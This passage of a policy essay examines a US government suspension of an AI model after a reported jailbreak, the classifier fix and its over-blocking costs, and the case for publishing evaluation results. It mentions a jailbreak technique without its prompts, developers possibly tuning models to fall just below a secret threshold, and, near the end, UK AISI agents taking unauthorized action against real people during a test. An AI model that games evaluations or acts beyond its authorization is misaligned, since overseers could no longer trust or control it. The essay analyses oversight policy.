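Anthropic chose and ran these comparisons itself, and it didn't explain how it had prompted the other models. The prompts matter because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the right part of a program. The comparisons also cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained. An official reading their report on June 12 might reasonably have asked whether the same technique could get help from Fable 5 that was more dangerous than anything a weaker model could give. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but outsiders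 have no evidence for this beyond Anthropic's statement.

#### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a better safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The controls were lifted 18 days after the order, and that time included the government's review. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can put an upper limit on how long a developer took to fix a known jailbreak.

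The 99 percent figure applies only to the specific technique in the report. Peng and colleagues tested a similar repair on older models, and it worked less well on new variants of an attack. Anthropic gave no figure for variants.

The repair also made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, but even a small one could affect many people because honest requests greatly outnumber attacks. For example, if a service handled 10 million harmless coding requests a day and a new classifier wrongly blocked another 0.1 percent of them, users would be interrupted 10,000 more times a day.

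When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This makes blocking less disruptive for honest programmers, who still get an answer. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. The repair therefore probably did more to satisfy the government than to keep these flaws from attackers. It could still be valuable if the technique might otherwise have led to something worse.

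#### What outsiders could check

While Fable 5 was offline, outsiders had no good way to judge whether the government should have acted. Without the Amazon report, they couldn't test weaker models on the same flaws. They couldn't try the technique on Fable 5 either, because nobody had access to the model. The government also had not published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it restricts a model. Anthropic's draft severity scale was partly an attempt to supply one.

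Anthropic answered some of these questions in its account of June 30, but outsiders still couldn't verify the 99 percent figure without the prompts. The company also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI seems not to have published this assessment, so the public learned of it from the company under review. Officials had reportedly told CAISI three weeks earlier to pause its public reports.

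The following month, FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but did not find one. This gave some independent support to that opinion, but the Amazon researchers had reported something much narrower than a universal jailbreak.

Keeping the technique private for those 18 days was sensible because Anthropic hadn't yet fixed the weakness, but keeping the severity private was harder to justify. An independent expert could have read the Amazon report, repeated the comparison with weaker models and published only a severity grade. If Anthropic was right, this might have shortened a suspension that affected every user of the model. If it was wrong, the public would have had better grounds for accepting the order.

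### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline was August 1, and the White House says it finalized the voluntary framework that day. It has described the framework only in general terms. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had not released it.

In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But on October 30 the cyber director's office wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's November 2 article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

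Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration now decides which AI products companies may release and which customers may use them. Such control would go beyond the order, which makes participation voluntary and rules out compulsory approval. But a company that watched the government restrict Fable 5 might not feel free to refuse. Only the framework could show whether companies face any penalty for staying out or receive any reward for joining.

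A bank or software company that becomes a trusted partner can also use its early access to a new model to find its own flaws before attackers or competitors have the model. The criteria for becoming a partner aren't public, so officials could favor companies they like, and a company they turned down would struggle to prove favoritism. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already warned in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

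### What secrecy protects

One advantage of secret tests is that developers can't train their models to pass them, which is also a reason MLCommons keeps its attacks private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI had built and kept private.

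| Test | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real programs | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public software test and about 36 points below it on the private one. Familiarity with the public tasks may explain part of why the public gap was smaller. The two tests also measure different skills, and every model scored above 70 on the public test, which left less room for a large gap.

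Keeping the threshold secret has a similar advantage. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the designation without making the model much less dangerous. A classified benchmark could also include unpatched software flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would directly help attackers.

A ranking of models by their skill at attacking software would also show criminals which model to jailbreak and foreign intelligence services which one to steal. Yet CAISI published such a ranking on July 17, about five weeks after the reported pause. The ExploitBench scores in the table come from its report on GLM-5.2, which used American models for comparison. CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the scores show roughly what a successful jailbreaker could gain. Since the government published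 these scores, it is hard to see why a separate report with similar figures for an American model would be too dangerous to publish.

The same report shows how to publish results without revealing the test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but never refused any of 10 longer tasks that involved building a working attack. Users can learn from this that the model's refusals depend heavily on how a request is framed, while the 30 malicious requests that CAISI used remain private.

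A last argument for secrecy is that companies may share more with a government that can keep secrets. The order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. This argument supports protecting unreleased models and trade secrets, but it gives little reason to keep the framework's rules secret, because the government wrote them.

### Proposals for outside checks

None of the government's main critics wants it to publish everything. In a June 26 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might try to steal or disrupt American AI. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The government has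 partly met his request by continuing to publish reports of that kind.

On September 9, 28 groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to the president. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework, but insist that it disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The groups argue that smaller companies and open-source developers will be at a disadvantage if only the largest developers know the rules, and that Congress needs to see the framework to write laws on the same subject.

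This demand is reasonable, although "standards" could be read to include the exact threshold, which developers might exploit if it were published. The government could publish who decides, what kinds of ability count, how long a review lasts and how a company can challenge the result, since an attacker would gain almost nothing from these details.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) tackles a different problem, which is that the NSA's director helps set the secret standard and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access to catch a mistake. The federation's plan has four steps:

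1. The Defense Department names several federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors.
2. Their experts, who already work in secure facilities, examine the evaluation standards and how the agencies apply them.
3. Government officials with security clearances still make the final decision.
4. NIST publishes criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency.

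These centers don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no commercial stake in the outcome. The federation admits that another review would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have government contracts and suitable staff.

The plan would probably catch technical errors, as Frowein did once the German navy had him test Enigma. But the centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are better placed to judge a company's model impartially than to challenge their sponsor. Expert review also doesn't guarantee that users hear of a weakness, as the private evaluation of TETRA's ciphers showed. Cleared assessors would be more useful to the public if they had to publish a short statement each year on how many models they reviewed, how often they disagreed with the NSA and whether the agency changed its decision.

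Jake Taylor, who established the center at NIST, would go further. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. He contrasts AI safety with mathematics, where an OpenAI system had produced new results along with proofs that others could check. Safety rarely allows such certainty, because no proof covers every prompt an attacker might try. Public benchmarks are also the easiest to train for, as the GLM-5.2 results suggest. It seems better to combine public tests that anyone can repeat with private ones that show whether the public scores are misleading.

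### The British comparison

UK AISI also tests models that companies share in confidence, but it has published results more steadily. In July it published how GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on two kinds of test. The first was a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. The second measured whether a model could plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network without help.

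The same month, British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together. They wrote *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within days of the model's release, while Moonshot was still preparing to let people download the weights. Once people had downloaded them, the company could not have withdrawn every copy. The timing shows that government testers can publish quickly enough to be useful, and that the American center could still take part in a public evaluation after the reported pause.

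Britain is less open about closed models, which UK AISI's main report on trends did not name. But even the anonymous figures let outsiders follow how well safeguards were holding up overall. The United States has published no similar summary of its classified test results, although totals that don't name models would help an attacker very little.

UK AISI has also reported that its own AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cybersecurity test. It published its findings and what it was doing in response. A classified program could have a similar accident, and its managers would have a strong incentive to keep it secret. Anyone harmed by such a test would need to hear about it, even if the government had good reason to withhold other information.
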